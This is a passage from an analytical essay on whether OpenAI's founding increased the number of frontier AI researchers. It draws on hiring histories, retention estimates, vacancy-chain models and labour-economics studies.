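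Shazeer became a leader of Gemini, and in June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) quotes Altman's reply that Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with since OpenAI's beginning, and that it "only took 10 years". Chief executives can be expected to flatter famous recruits, but if Altman meant it, Shazeer resembles Andrew Tulloch, whom OpenAI wanted in 2016 and who stayed at Facebook. Shazeer stayed at Google for nearly six years after OpenAI opened, then left to start his own company.

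Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, recalled a time when DeepMind bragged that nobody ever left. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, had also left to found a start-up. To keep its most valued researchers, Google had been giving them stock that vested sooner than usual.

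Neither Jumper nor Shazeer publicly explained his decision. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists money, computing power, a company's chance of leading the field and trust in its leaders among the things top researchers weigh. OpenAI and Anthropic had an advantage in money because both expected to go public soon, and their shares might rise more than Google's. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic, so neither company would exist if OpenAI had never been founded, and Jumper and Shazeer would have needed somewhere else to go or a different reason to leave.

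The departures in August 2026 depend less on OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le joined him. Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested in the new firm and agreed to supply its computing, so the parting seems to have been friendly. Hassabis gave up day-to-day management on the same day but stayed, becoming chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) also mentions employees who said they had resigned over an April agreement that lets the American military use Google's technology. They might have objected to such an agreement even if OpenAI had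 never been founded.

Vinyals and Le are especially useful for comparison because they wrote a well-known 2014 paper about machine translation with Sutskever when all three worked at Google. Sutskever left at the end of 2015. The other two stayed for more than ten years after that, even though they must have had many chances to leave. Two people are a tiny sample, and it would be easy to pick another pair who left early. But they are a counterexample to the transformer authors, whose record alone would suggest that Google loses nearly all its best people within five years.

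### The falling chance of staying

The early departures give a rough rate of 8% a year. Between June 2017 and the end of 2020, the seven transformer authors still at Google, together with Goodfellow after his return, spent about 25 person-years there. Two of them, Gomez and Goodfellow, left, and neither went to OpenAI. With only two departures, the rate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 29%, and even that assumes the departures were independent.

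After 2020 the rate should be higher, since Google's researchers had more complaints about it by then and better prospects outside. It should also be well below what the transformer authors did, because OpenAI helped to cause some of those departures and most researchers were less famous. A rate of 15% a year seems reasonable. For someone at Google at the end of 2015, the chance of still being there is then

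*s* = 0.92ⁿ up to 2020, and *s* = 0.92⁵ × 0.85ᵐ after it,

where *n* is the number of years since 2015 and *m* the number since 2020.

Leaving Google does not always mean leaving frontier research. Of the seven authors who had left before ChatGPT, five went to OpenAI or to start-ups that were building large AI models, and the other two went into blockchain and biotechnology. Without OpenAI, a smaller share of those who left would have found such work, perhaps half. The chance of being at any frontier lab is then

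*p* = *s* + 0.5(1 − *s*).

The table compares these estimates for a world without OpenAI with what the transformer authors actually did. Their record starts in 2018 because the group had not fully formed by the end of 2016.

| End of year | Transformer authors at Google | Still at Google, *s* | At any frontier lab, *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2018 | 7 of 8 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
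| 2020 | 6 of 8 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 2022 | 1 of 8 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 2024 | 1 of 8 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 2026 | 0 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

Shazeer is the only author who was at Google in 2024, and he had left and come back. The formula for *s* doesn't count people who return, so the chance of being at Google in a given year is a little higher than the table shows.

The estimates for the first few years are fairly safe. The invented Google researcher in the earlier table had a *p* of 0.65 by 2019, which looks too low, since the method here gives about 0.86. The 2026 result depends much more on the assumed rate. If people had kept leaving at 8% a year, *s* would be 0.40, and if the rate had risen to 25% after 2020, it would be 0.12. Even at 8%, someone who turned down OpenAI in 2015 to stay at Google would probably have left by 2026.

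## People who became AI researchers at OpenAI

Few of the recruits whose alternatives are well documented fit Musk's launch-day advice to hire brilliant people before they finished their degrees or achieved a breakthrough. Sutskever and Goodfellow, for example, already worked at Google, and Schulman and Zaremba had rival offers. If OpenAI added many people to frontier research, most were probably people no other lab was trying to hire.

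OpenAI's growth plans made such people hard to do without. *OpenAI Email Archives* shows that Sutskever proposed in July 2017 to grow from 55 staff to 80 by January 2018, 120 by January 2019 and 200 by January 2020. This meant adding 145 people in 30 months, or growing by about 68% a year. Universities could not train new specialists nearly that fast. OpenAI could outbid its rivals for trained people, or hire people without the usual training and let them learn on the job. Only the second option would directly add researchers to the field.

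### The intake of January 2017

OpenAI published short biographies of its new staff several times in its first year or so. It wrote them before anyone knew which recruits would become famous, so they are a better guide to its hiring than later profiles of its stars. *Team update*, from January 2017, has the longest list, with 15 new people and seven former interns. OpenAI had 45 staff at the time.

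Of the 15, only Yaroslav Bulatov had worked at a frontier lab, Google Brain. Five others had some record in AI, mostly from universities and start-ups. The biographies of the other nine mention no AI research. Alex Ray had a degree in textile engineering and had built radio encryption for small satellites. Christopher Berner had worked at Facebook on software for searching very large databases.

The nine are a high share of the 15, but not all of them became researchers. OpenAI hired one, Erika Reinhardt, as engineering director, to help manage the team. In 2019 Brockman wrote that a quarter of the staff mainly used software skills, a quarter mainly machine-learning skills, and half combined the two. He had earlier said in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* that engineers could be productive at OpenAI "from day one", and that some specialised in running its computing systems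 while others worked closer to the machine learning. If half of the nine went on to do research, four or five people from the intake became AI researchers at OpenAI.

Most of the seven former interns were already studying machine learning at universities such as Berkeley and Stanford. Like Schulman, they would probably have gone to a frontier lab before long. Prafulla Dhariwal comes closest to Musk's description. He was still an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when Brockman welcomed him in *Team update* in May 2016, and he had won gold medals in the international mathematics, physics and astronomy olympiads. Without OpenAI, he would presumably have finished his degree and then chosen between doctoral programmes and companies, so he probably entered AI research at least a year earlier because of OpenAI.

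Some recruits with unusual backgrounds had changed fields before OpenAI existed. Yura Burda had a doctorate in mathematics, but according to OpenAI's *Team++*, from the spring of 2016, he had switched to machine learning a year and a half earlier. Rafał Józefowicz had started in finance and had also worked on deep learning for a year and a half. The language model that Brockman cited as Józefowicz's achievement came from Google Brain, so he had become a researcher at Google before OpenAI hired him.

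### Radford and his co-author

Alec Radford is the usual example of a researcher whom OpenAI discovered. He has no doctorate and was the lead author of the 2018 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT language models. *How a couple of Olin College students helped spark the AI chatbot* (Pressman, 2023) describes how Radford and Slater Victoroff entered machine-learning competitions from their dormitory at Olin College, a small engineering college near Boston. They founded a start-up, Indico, with two other students and dropped out to run it.

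Radford had already had a breakthrough when OpenAI hired him, so he does not fit Musk's advice. At Indico, he and Luke Metz developed DCGAN, a version of Goodfellow's generative adversarial networks that made unusually coherent images. Soumith Chintala of FAIR helped them get it published. OpenAI named DCGAN as Radford's main achievement when it welcomed him.

People who knew Radford disagree about why he left. In April 2016 Nvidia's chief executive presented DCGAN in a keynote and credited Yann LeCun's laboratory. Victoroff told Pressman that this slight was a big part of the reason. But OpenAI announced Radford's arrival before a conference in early May, so he may well have been discussing the job before the speech. Graham Brooks, an investor in Indico, thinks Radford needed computing power that only the large West Coast companies could pay for. Brooks said this in 2023, when the cost of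 language models was widely known, and hindsight may have influenced his account. Radford himself said in 2016 that the job was "kind of similar to joining a graduate program".

None of these explanations is specific to OpenAI. Google and Facebook could also have offered recognition, computers and time to learn. Metz's career is evidence for this. He had been to the same college, worked at the same start-up and co-written the same paper, but he moved to Google at about the same time to join the Google Brain Residency, a one-year training programme. He did not join OpenAI until 2022.

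Unlike Metz, Radford had not graduated, but that would probably not have stopped Google from hiring him, since Chris Olah got an internship at Google Brain without an undergraduate degree, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview with him. Radford had also co-founded Indico, while Metz had joined it only in 2015, so Radford had more reason to stay. His *p* is about 0.6 by the end of 2016, assuming a 0.9 chance of an offer from another frontier lab and a 0.7 chance that he would have accepted it by then. By the end of 2018 it might have been 0.8. OpenAI probably relocated him, though Google might not have given him the same freedom to choose his work.

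### Engineers who changed fields

Tom Brown is a better example of someone who learned research at OpenAI. He studied computational cognitive science at MIT and then co-founded Grouper, a company that used Facebook data to match people who might like to meet. In 2014, friends persuaded him that machines might reach human-level intelligence within his lifetime, and he began to study AI on his own. He knew some of the people at OpenAI, and after it opened he went to see if he "could help out in some way" (IANS, 2026). OpenAI hired him to do engineering. He remembers being one of the first 20 employees, though his name first appears in the list from January 2017, when there were 45.

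Brown had therefore decided to move into AI a year before OpenAI existed, but he still needed somewhere to do it. By December 2017 he was working at Google and was first author on a paper there. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané et al., 2017) described an image that people could print and place in a scene to make a computer-vision system misidentify what was there. Google employed him as a researcher, but only after OpenAI had given him a chance to become one. He might have reached Google without OpenAI, but more slowly. A reasonable *p* is 0.15 for his first year at OpenAI and 0.45 two years later.

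Catherine Olsson was leaving a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University, which she had found slow and solitary, and wanted to go back to software. She told an interviewer that she had assumed she would have to "go do data science at a company I don't care about" (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *PhD or programming?*). Then she wrote to Brockman, whom she knew slightly from MIT, to ask about jobs at OpenAI, which was hiring software engineers. She joined temporarily in 2016 and was full-time by January 2017. By late 2018 she was doing research at Google Brain, on Goodfellow's team.

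The job Olsson expected to take was not in frontier research, so without OpenAI she would not have been a frontier researcher in 2017, though she might have become one later. She also said that deep learning was on the rise and that it was a good time to join for ordinary reasons of prestige and pay. Those reasons would have attracted her to other labs too, if one had been willing to hire her.

Daniel Ziegler began a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford with little experience in the subject and took leave after two weeks. In January 2018 he asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, what to study. For six weeks he and a housemate read one or two papers a day on deep reinforcement learning and programmed the main methods themselves. OpenAI then hired him as an engineer on the safety team. He also had an offer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit in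 Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Without OpenAI, Ziegler might have joined the institute, which was not a frontier lab, or gone back to Stanford. He thought a doctorate might have taken six years. If he had finished one and then gone to a frontier lab, he would have arrived about six years later than he did. DeepMind also had a safety team and might have hired him sooner than that.

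Brockman's retraining took longer than Ziegler's, even though he had experts around him. When he left Stripe in 2015, he had decided to start a company instead of becoming a manager. He told Stratechery that Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, sent him to Altman, hoping Altman would persuade him to stay. Brockman told Altman he was thinking of "doing something in AI", and Altman said he was too. Without that meeting, Brockman would probably still have founded an AI company, but he would have been its manager and chief programmer because he couldn't yet do the research.

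Brockman still couldn't do machine learning after a year and a half at OpenAI. In *How I became a machine learning practitioner*, he describes his first attempt, in July 2017, when he tried to train a neural network to play the computer game Dota 2 by imitating human players. Small bugs kept spoiling his results, and a colleague, Jie Tang, soon got better ones without using Brockman's code. Brockman went back to software. In November 2018 he set aside three months to study, worked through OpenAI's training course and built a chatbot by modifying GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model. After that he was ready for a real research project, with Sutskever as one of his two advisers.

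OpenAI made Brockman a machine-learning practitioner, but it also delayed him, because his software skills were always in demand and he kept putting off learning new ones. The obstacle he describes was mostly psychological, because he did not want to be a beginner again. He could have studied anywhere for three months, as Ziegler did, but colleagues who would take him seriously afterwards would have been much harder to find outside a frontier lab.

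### Theorists, traders and physicists

Jakub Pachocki, who later became OpenAI's chief scientist, had just finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University on the theory of optimisation when he joined. He had co-invented the fastest known methods for two problems in that field, and he had won Google's programming contest, Code Jam. The obvious alternatives were a university post as a theorist or a very good software job. Google knew him as a programmer, and if it had hired him to write software for its products, he would not have been a frontier researcher.

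The Dota project also made Pachocki's reputation. Brockman says that Pachocki and Szymon Sidor doubted the common view within OpenAI that reinforcement learning methods would not work at a larger scale. They wrote a system called Rapid to spread the training over many machines, and the results kept improving as they enlarged it every two weeks or so. Sidor had worked on reinforcement learning before, at an AI start-up called Vicarious. Pachocki had not published in the area, so a lab that hired only on research record would have had little reason to give him the job.

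OpenAI seems to have accepted contest results in place of such a record. Marcin Andrychowicz, who joined in 2016 after a year in deep learning, had three gold medals from the International Olympiad in Informatics, the main programming competition for school pupils. Filip Wolski had won the same olympiad, then spent several years in high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell securities within fractions of a second. In August 2016, OpenAI announced that he had joined, along with Dario Amodei, who came from Google Brain. Amodei would have been a frontier researcher without OpenAI, but Wolski would most likely have stayed in trading.

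Mark Chen also came from trading, in 2018, and had become OpenAI's chief research officer by 2025. His later rank doesn't show whether he would have entered AI research without OpenAI. Several companies had programmes for people changing fields in 2018. Trading firms pay very well, so a trader who leaves for a research lab must want to do research, and might have tried another lab if OpenAI had not existed.

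The physicists Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish worked at OpenAI on scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a language model will improve with more computing power, more data or a larger network. Kaplan kept his post as a professor at Johns Hopkins University while he worked with OpenAI. Pieter Abbeel would have studied AI at Berkeley without OpenAI, but Kaplan would probably have worked mainly on physics, so OpenAI brought him into AI research as well as into the frontier labs.

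McCandlish was earlier in his career than Kaplan, between his doctorate and a permanent job. Many more people train in physics than can get permanent posts, so he might have left the field anyway, and Google's residency accepted physicists. His *p* should therefore be higher than Kaplan's, perhaps 0.25 for his first year.

### Fellows, Scholars and residents

OpenAI began to train outsiders more systematically in 2018. Its Fellows programme was a paid six-month apprenticeship for people who wanted to do AI research but had no formal background in it. Its Scholars programme paid classes of about eight people from under-represented groups to study deep learning for a few months and complete a project. Brockman, who studied from the Fellows' course, concluded from both programmes that good software engineers who knew linear algebra and probability could become machine-learning engineers in a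 few months.

The Residency later served a similar purpose on a larger scale. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that it took about 30 people a year for six months each and paid them at an annual rate of $210,000, or about $105,000 for the six months. It had no formal requirements for education or experience, but applicants needed the same skill in mathematics and programming that OpenAI expected of permanent staff. OpenAI wanted people from fields such as physics and neuroscience. Jackie Hehir, who managed the program, said it was not for people seeking doctorates in machine learning or for employees of other AI labs.

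The Residency is the clearest case of OpenAI setting out to add researchers to the field, because it was aimed almost entirely at people who were not already AI researchers. It is less clear how many residents OpenAI hired permanently. Hehir said that nearly every resident who performed well was offered a permanent job, and that everyone offered one had accepted, but she did not say how many performed well. If two-thirds did, the Residency produced about 20 permanent staff a year, and if nine-tenths did, about 27. Hehir was also speaking to possible applicants, so she would naturally present the prospects favourably.

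It is also very hard to picture 2025 without OpenAI. Lazarus mentions an estimate that only about 2,000 people worldwide could push forward the most advanced AI research, and Meta was reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million to join. That shortage gave every large lab a reason to train its own people. Part of the shortage came from the boom that followed ChatGPT, so without OpenAI there might have been less demand for new researchers and fewer programmes of any kind to train them.

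### Who else would have taken them

A talented outsider who wanted to do AI research in 2018 could apply to several companies besides OpenAI. Google Brain started its residency in June 2016, when OpenAI was six months old and had only a few dozen staff, so Google would very probably have started it without OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (November 2018) advised engineers to consider one-year programmes at Google, Facebook, Uber and Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

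Applying was not the same as getting in, however. Google Brain chose its first 27 residents from more than 2,200 applicants, an acceptance rate of about 1.2%. Suppose that someone good enough for OpenAI had 20 times the average applicant's chance:

20 × 27 ÷ 2,200 ≈ 0.25.

Such a person would still probably have received a rejection. But people can apply more than once, and three applications at these odds would give a chance of

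1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

of getting in somewhere. The true figure would be lower, because labs tend to reject the same people for the same reasons. Even so, the sum suggests that many of OpenAI's outsiders would have entered the field a year or two later and that many others would have given up. Someone with a good job in software or trading might not have applied three times.

Fixed intakes also complicate the count. If Brown had taken one of Google's 27 places in 2016, Google would have turned away someone it actually accepted. OpenAI's founding would then have moved Brown from one lab to another and freed a place at Google for that person, who would be the one researcher added to the field. In the earlier formula, *b*, the share of lost posts that go to outsiders, is close to 1 for a residency place.

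OpenAI also demanded less previous experience than its rivals. In its 2018 guide, 80,000 Hours grouped safety jobs by whether they required machine learning experience. DeepMind's openings did, and OpenAI was the only frontier lab with an opening that did not, for a software engineer on its safety team. 80,000 Hours also expected research engineering jobs outside safety at other industrial labs to be more competitive. This evidence covers only one month and one kind of work, but it agrees with the lists from 2016 and 2017, which show that OpenAI hired engineers and let some of them become researchers later.

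The same guide weakens the case that OpenAI's training was indispensable. It estimated that an engineer needed at least 200 hours of focused work to learn to program and debug machine-learning methods. Ziegler's six weeks, at 40 hours a week, came to 240 hours, so his preparation was not unusually fast. Engineers at the large technology companies could also study at work, and some of them had full-time rotation programmes in machine learning. Berner might have retrained that way at Facebook. If learning the basics takes so little time, OpenAI's contribution was mainly to offer a research job afterwards.

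Other events also drew people into the field. In Modern Descartes' *My Path to Machine Learning* (2017), a former back-end engineer at the software company HubSpot writes that he vividly remembered hearing that DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten a professional at the board game Go. He left to concentrate on machine learning, and by March 2017 he was working on it at Verily, a health-research company that shares a parent company with Google. OpenAI had no part in either step. But Verily was not a frontier lab, so his career also shows that a capable engineer who entered the field could easily end up outside one.

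The table gives rough values of *p* for the nine people whose cases are easiest to judge, in their first year as AI researchers at OpenAI and two years later.

| | Likely alternative | *p*, first year | *p*, two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radford | Google Brain or FAIR | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Brockman | His own AI company | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Brown | Engineering, while applying to labs | 0.15 | 0.45 |
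| Olsson | Data science | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Ziegler | A safety nonprofit or a doctorate | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Pachocki | University theory or software | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Chen | Trading | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| McCandlish | Physics or data science | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Kaplan | His physics professorship | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.75 | 3.00 |

On these guesses, OpenAI added 7.25 of the nine researchers to the frontier labs in their first year. Two years later the figure is 6, if all nine were still working at a frontier lab. It falls by 1.25 because some of them would have joined one less than two years later without OpenAI. A longer delay in joining, like Ziegler's possible six years, would still count as an addition in both columns.

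### People without a famous career

These nine are a biased sample, because most of them are known for having succeeded. An engineer who joined OpenAI in 2017, tried machine learning for six months and went back to databases doesn't get profiled. Brockman would have looked like that engineer if he had left in the summer of 2018, after his failed attempt on Dota. A list of famous successful outsiders would look much the same whether a third of all outsiders became researchers or nearly all of them did.

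The bias also affects what we know about the rivals. Google sometimes accepted people with unusual records, such as Metz and Olah, but there is almost no record of the more than 2,100 people it rejected in 2016. Some of them may have been as able as Brown. Looking only at people who got into Google makes that route seem easier than it was, and OpenAI less necessary.

The January 2017 intake avoids much of this problem, since it includes people who never became well known. Suppose again that half of the nine without AI research in their biographies became researchers, with an average *p* of 0.15 at the end of that year. Give the five who had some record in AI an average of 0.3, because other labs might have wanted them, and give Bulatov 0.9. If those six all did research, the number added is

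(4.5 × 0.85) + (5 × 0.7) + (1 × 0.1) ≈ 7.4

out of 10.5 researchers, or about 70%. For the four founding students and Abbeel, the share at the end of 2016 was 38%. OpenAI apparently added more people per hire once it had finished recruiting the ones whom everyone wanted. The result is sensitive to the middle group. If other labs would have taken most of those five, with an average *p* of 0.7, the share falls to about 52%.

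## Whether Google and the universities replaced the people they lost

When OpenAI hired someone from Google, the field could still grow by one person if someone from outside the field eventually filled the vacancy. How often that happened depends on how employers responded to losing people.

### Following one vacancy

The American sociologist Harrison White showed how to trace such effects in *Chains of Opportunity* (1970) by following vacancies rather than people. When someone leaves a job to fill a vacancy elsewhere, the vacancy passes to their old employer. This series, called a vacancy chain, ends when an employer abolishes the empty post or fills it with someone who did not have a job, such as a new graduate.

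Suppose a researcher leaves Google Brain for OpenAI in January 2016. Google hires a replacement from FAIR in April, and FAIR hires an assistant professor in September. Google Brain and FAIR are now back to full strength, and the frontier labs have gained the professor. The university advertises the professor's post over the winter and fills it in September 2017 with a new PhD graduate. The graduate leaves no post empty, so the chain of vacancies ends there, 20 months after it began.

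A replacement added to AI research as a whole only if she would otherwise have worked outside it, at a bank for example. If she would otherwise have joined DeepMind, then DeepMind was one recruit short and may have hired someone else in turn.

White's models treat each step as a matter of chance. Suppose that a frontier lab with a vacancy fills it from another frontier lab with probability *f*, fills it from outside with probability *o*, and leaves it empty with probability *e*. These add up to 1. A hire from another frontier lab only passes the vacancy on, to a lab that faces the same chances. So *b*, the share of lost posts that end up with an outsider, satisfies

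*b* = *o* + *fb*, which gives *b* = *o* ÷ (*o* + *e*).

If *f* is 0.5, *o* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.2, then *b* is 0.6, and the average chain passes through 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 labs. Chains are longer when labs hire from one another, but *b* changes only if the ratio of *o* to *e* changes too. We would therefore learn very little about whether the field grew from evidence that Google replaced a researcher with someone from FAIR.

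Someone who turns down a job can also leave a vacancy. If DeepMind had one opening in mind for John Schulman, it could offer it to somebody else when he chose OpenAI. In *The Ecological Dynamics of Careers*, Cohen extends White's model to the founding of organisations and argues that a new employer strongly affects not only the people it hires but also people at other organisations. Her analysis of job moves in one industry generally supports this.

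The model fits some employers better than others. *No Vacancies?* (2016) points out that the model grew out of bureaucracies, where narrowly defined positions exist separately from the people in them, and that many firms no longer work that way. A university department with a fixed number of professors still more or less works that way, but the frontier labs of 2015 may not have, since they seem to have been hiring nearly every good researcher they could find.

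### When new money mainly raises pay

If good researchers are scarce and take years to train, a new employer with a lot of money may simply drive up their pay. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that US government spending on research had often done this. He used wages from the Current Population Survey, a large official survey of American households. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay, so a significant fraction of any extra government money went to higher wages. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well such spending works might be 30 to 50% too high.

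*Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Postrel, 1999) compares engineers by field, using data from 1968 to 1994, when much of the money went to defence. Pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence. This is evidence against a general rise in engineers' pay, which would have benefited both groups.

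Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, explains the point with simple arithmetic. If researchers are the only input, spending on research is

*E* = *N* × *w*,

the number of researchers multiplied by their average wage. *E* can go up without any change in *N*. Between 1980 and 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy, and by Goolsbee's estimates this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. If spending on physicists also rose by 11%, it paid for only

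1.11 ÷ 1.062 ≈ 1.045

times as many physicists as before, an increase of 4.5%.

OpenAI resembled a government programme in one respect, since its donors' money did not depend on selling anything. When it hired, it raised the price of researchers for everyone else. Suppose that a 1% rise in pay brings *u*% more people into the field and makes the existing employers cut their research staff by *d*%. If OpenAI hires *H* people, pay rises until the newcomers and the people whom other employers give up together make *H*. The field then gains

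*H* × *u* ÷ (*u* + *d*).

With 50 hires, a *u* of 0.2 and a *d* of 0.8, the field gains 10 people, and the other employers end up with 40 fewer. If *u* and *d* are equal, the field gains 25.

ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) disputes that public research money crowds out private research. It cites a World Bank working paper which finds that government funding significantly increases investment in research. That does not really answer Goolsbee, because investment also rises when salaries do. Cockburn and Henderson's review, which ITIF also cites, is a better reply. They knew of no systematic quantitative study that had found a negative effect of public science in the life-sciences industry. Public science produces results that companies can use, which may make up for the higher wages. OpenAI published its early work too, so Google got something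 back for the people it lost, though this did not increase the number of researchers.

The supply of scientists eventually responds to pay, but Romer blames American undergraduate education for much of the delay. Although computers transformed the economy in the 1980s and 1990s, American universities awarded about as many bachelor's degrees in computer science at the end of that period as at the start. The number of doctorates in natural science and engineering did grow, from about 12,500 a year in 1986 to 19,000 in 1995. American citizens accounted for roughly 2,000 of that increase and foreigners for 4,500.

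Something similar happened later in AI. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) found that between 2001 and 2019 the share of AI researchers who were born in the United States and worked in industry fell by 5.5 percentage points, while the shares from China and India rose by 3.8 and 2.0. Immigration can quickly relieve an American shortage of researchers, but it does less to relieve a worldwide one. It adds to the field when a student comes who could not have trained at home, but not when an experienced researcher moves from Paris to California.

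### How quickly the supply of AI researchers grew

A doctorate takes around five years, so a student who started one in the autumn of 2016 because of the salaries at Google and OpenAI would have finished in about 2021. Nearly all the extra researchers the labs hired before 2020 must therefore have been already trained or in training when OpenAI opened.

Many of those people changed subject. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, collected 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020. Deep learning's share of them rose from a negligible level in 2012 to about 30% in 2019. New doctorates alone could hardly have changed the field that fast, so researchers trained in other methods must have taken it up. Romer's bottleneck matters less when a good statistician or computer-vision researcher can learn the new method in a year.

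But counts of authors exaggerate the supply of researchers. The same papers had 1,165,913 authors, and only 294,000 of them, about a quarter, appeared on more than one paper. Jurowetzki and colleagues thought the larger number was implausible and suspected errors in the data. Many of the real authors had only applied AI to a problem in another field, and Google Brain would not have considered them for a research job.

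The labs that lost people to OpenAI do not seem to have shrunk. Google had the equivalent of 167 full papers at the main AI conference in 2019, counting only its authors' share of each joint paper. Stanford came second with 82. After 2015, Google also took a larger share of the researchers who moved from leading universities to companies, and Facebook became a much more important destination.

Pay rose at the same time. Akcigit and colleagues linked published papers to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. In 2015 dollars, pay for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Companies employed 48% of the researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The supply of researchers available to companies could therefore grow, but companies had to pay far more for the best people, as Goolsbee's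 argument would predict. Much of that supply came from universities, so the frontier labs could grow quickly by hiring academics even when the total number of people able to do the work was growing slowly.

Google's growth does not prove that it replaced the researchers it lost. Suppose Google Brain had money for 40 new researchers in 2016 and found 60 who were good enough. If it then lost someone to OpenAI, it could hire one of the 20 it would otherwise have turned away. But if it had money for 60 and found only 40, it would have hired all 40 anyway, and the loss would leave it one person short. In both cases, the lab would appear from outside to be growing fast and replacing its losses.

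Google's conduct suggests that it had too few places for beginners and too few top researchers. Its residency had far more applicants than it could take, so it could easily have refilled a place there. But it would hardly have offered Sutskever $6 million a year if it could have found someone comparable for much less.

For 2016, a reasonable guess for *b* is 0.8 for a residency place or a similar junior post and 0.3 for a post held by a well-known researcher. The founding students were somewhere in between, as beginners whom several labs already wanted, so 0.5 seems fair for them. On the earlier estimates, 3.1 of the four students and Pieter Abbeel would have been at another frontier lab at the end of 2016. If outsiders took half of those places, the frontier labs gained

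1.9 + 0.5 × 3.1 ≈ 3.5

people from OpenAI's five hires, instead of 1.9. The replacements would on average have been less experienced, and some would have arrived a year or more after the post became free.

### Professors who left for companies

When a frontier lab hires a professor to fill a vacancy, the university loses a teacher. If the university does not find a replacement who is as good, its later students may learn less, which would leave the labs with fewer good graduates to hire.

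Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, used LinkedIn to identify AI professors at North American universities who had taken a job at a company or founded one. They found 211 who left between 2004 and 2018, including one in 2004, 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. Google and DeepMind together hired 22 of the 211, Amazon hired 16 and Microsoft 12, and 62 started their own companies. At four universities that Gofman and Jin checked in detail, their LinkedIn sample covered 71% of the AI professors. If coverage was similar elsewhere, the true number of departures was nearer 300.

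They then compared the number of AI start-ups founded by graduates of universities that lost many AI professors with the number founded by graduates of universities that lost few. They controlled for lasting differences between universities and for changes that affected all of them in the same year. An increase of one standard deviation in departures of tenured professors, four to six years before a student graduated, was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders among the graduates and 20% less early funding for each AI start-up, or about $1.66 million less. They found no significant effect on the number or funding of other information-technology start-ups. The damage came mainly from the loss of tenured professors and of those who worked on deep learning.

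Gofman and Jin's estimates are indirect evidence that universities did not fully replace the professors who left. They counted departures whether or not the university hired a replacement, so their estimates already include the benefit of any replacements. The effect was strongest for departures that mostly happened before the students arrived. Those students should have been little affected if their departments had quickly found equally good deep-learning professors.

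The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A summary of the same research in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), based on a smaller sample of entrepreneurs, reported a 13% fall in the number of founders. The average university produced only two AI founders every three years, so either percentage is a fraction of one person. Founding a company is also different from doing research. A graduate who gives up on a start-up may take a job at Google, in which case the frontier labs gain both the professor and the graduate. Gofman and Jin found no sign that departing professors hired away the students who would have founded companies, but they did not follow everyone who became a researcher.

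Their result for doctoral students is more encouraging. They counted the winners of prestigious AI fellowships who enrolled at each university, and found no evidence that losing professors made it harder to attract these students. The universities therefore went on admitting the kind of student the labs wanted to hire, although the students may have had less expert teaching.

Many departures created no vacancy. Of the 211 professors, 70 kept a university affiliation while they worked for a company or ran one. Abbeel's leave from Berkeley also created no vacancy. The university could find someone to teach his courses for a year, but it could not give his chair to a new professor while he might come back, so no vacancy chain could start there until he resigned. The number of computer scientists at universities rose by nearly 20% in ten years, according to Higher Ed Dive's summary of a Wall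 Street Journal article. But that total includes lecturers and specialists in other fields, such as databases, so it doesn't show whether universities replaced the deep learning professors they lost.

Jurowetzki and colleagues studied academic researchers more generally. They followed 60,701 people who had published on AI over at least five years, and identified each person's main employer from the affiliations on their papers. About 8% of them, 4,751 people, moved from a university or another public institution to a company. Researchers who worked on deep learning were more likely to go. With only basic characteristics held constant, the coefficient for deep learning was 0.568, which means that their chance of leaving in a given year was

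e^0.568 ≈ 1.76

times that of others. Once the calculation also included citations, number of papers and connections with other researchers, the ratio fell to about 1.19. Companies seem to have wanted deep-learning researchers largely because so many of them were also highly cited.

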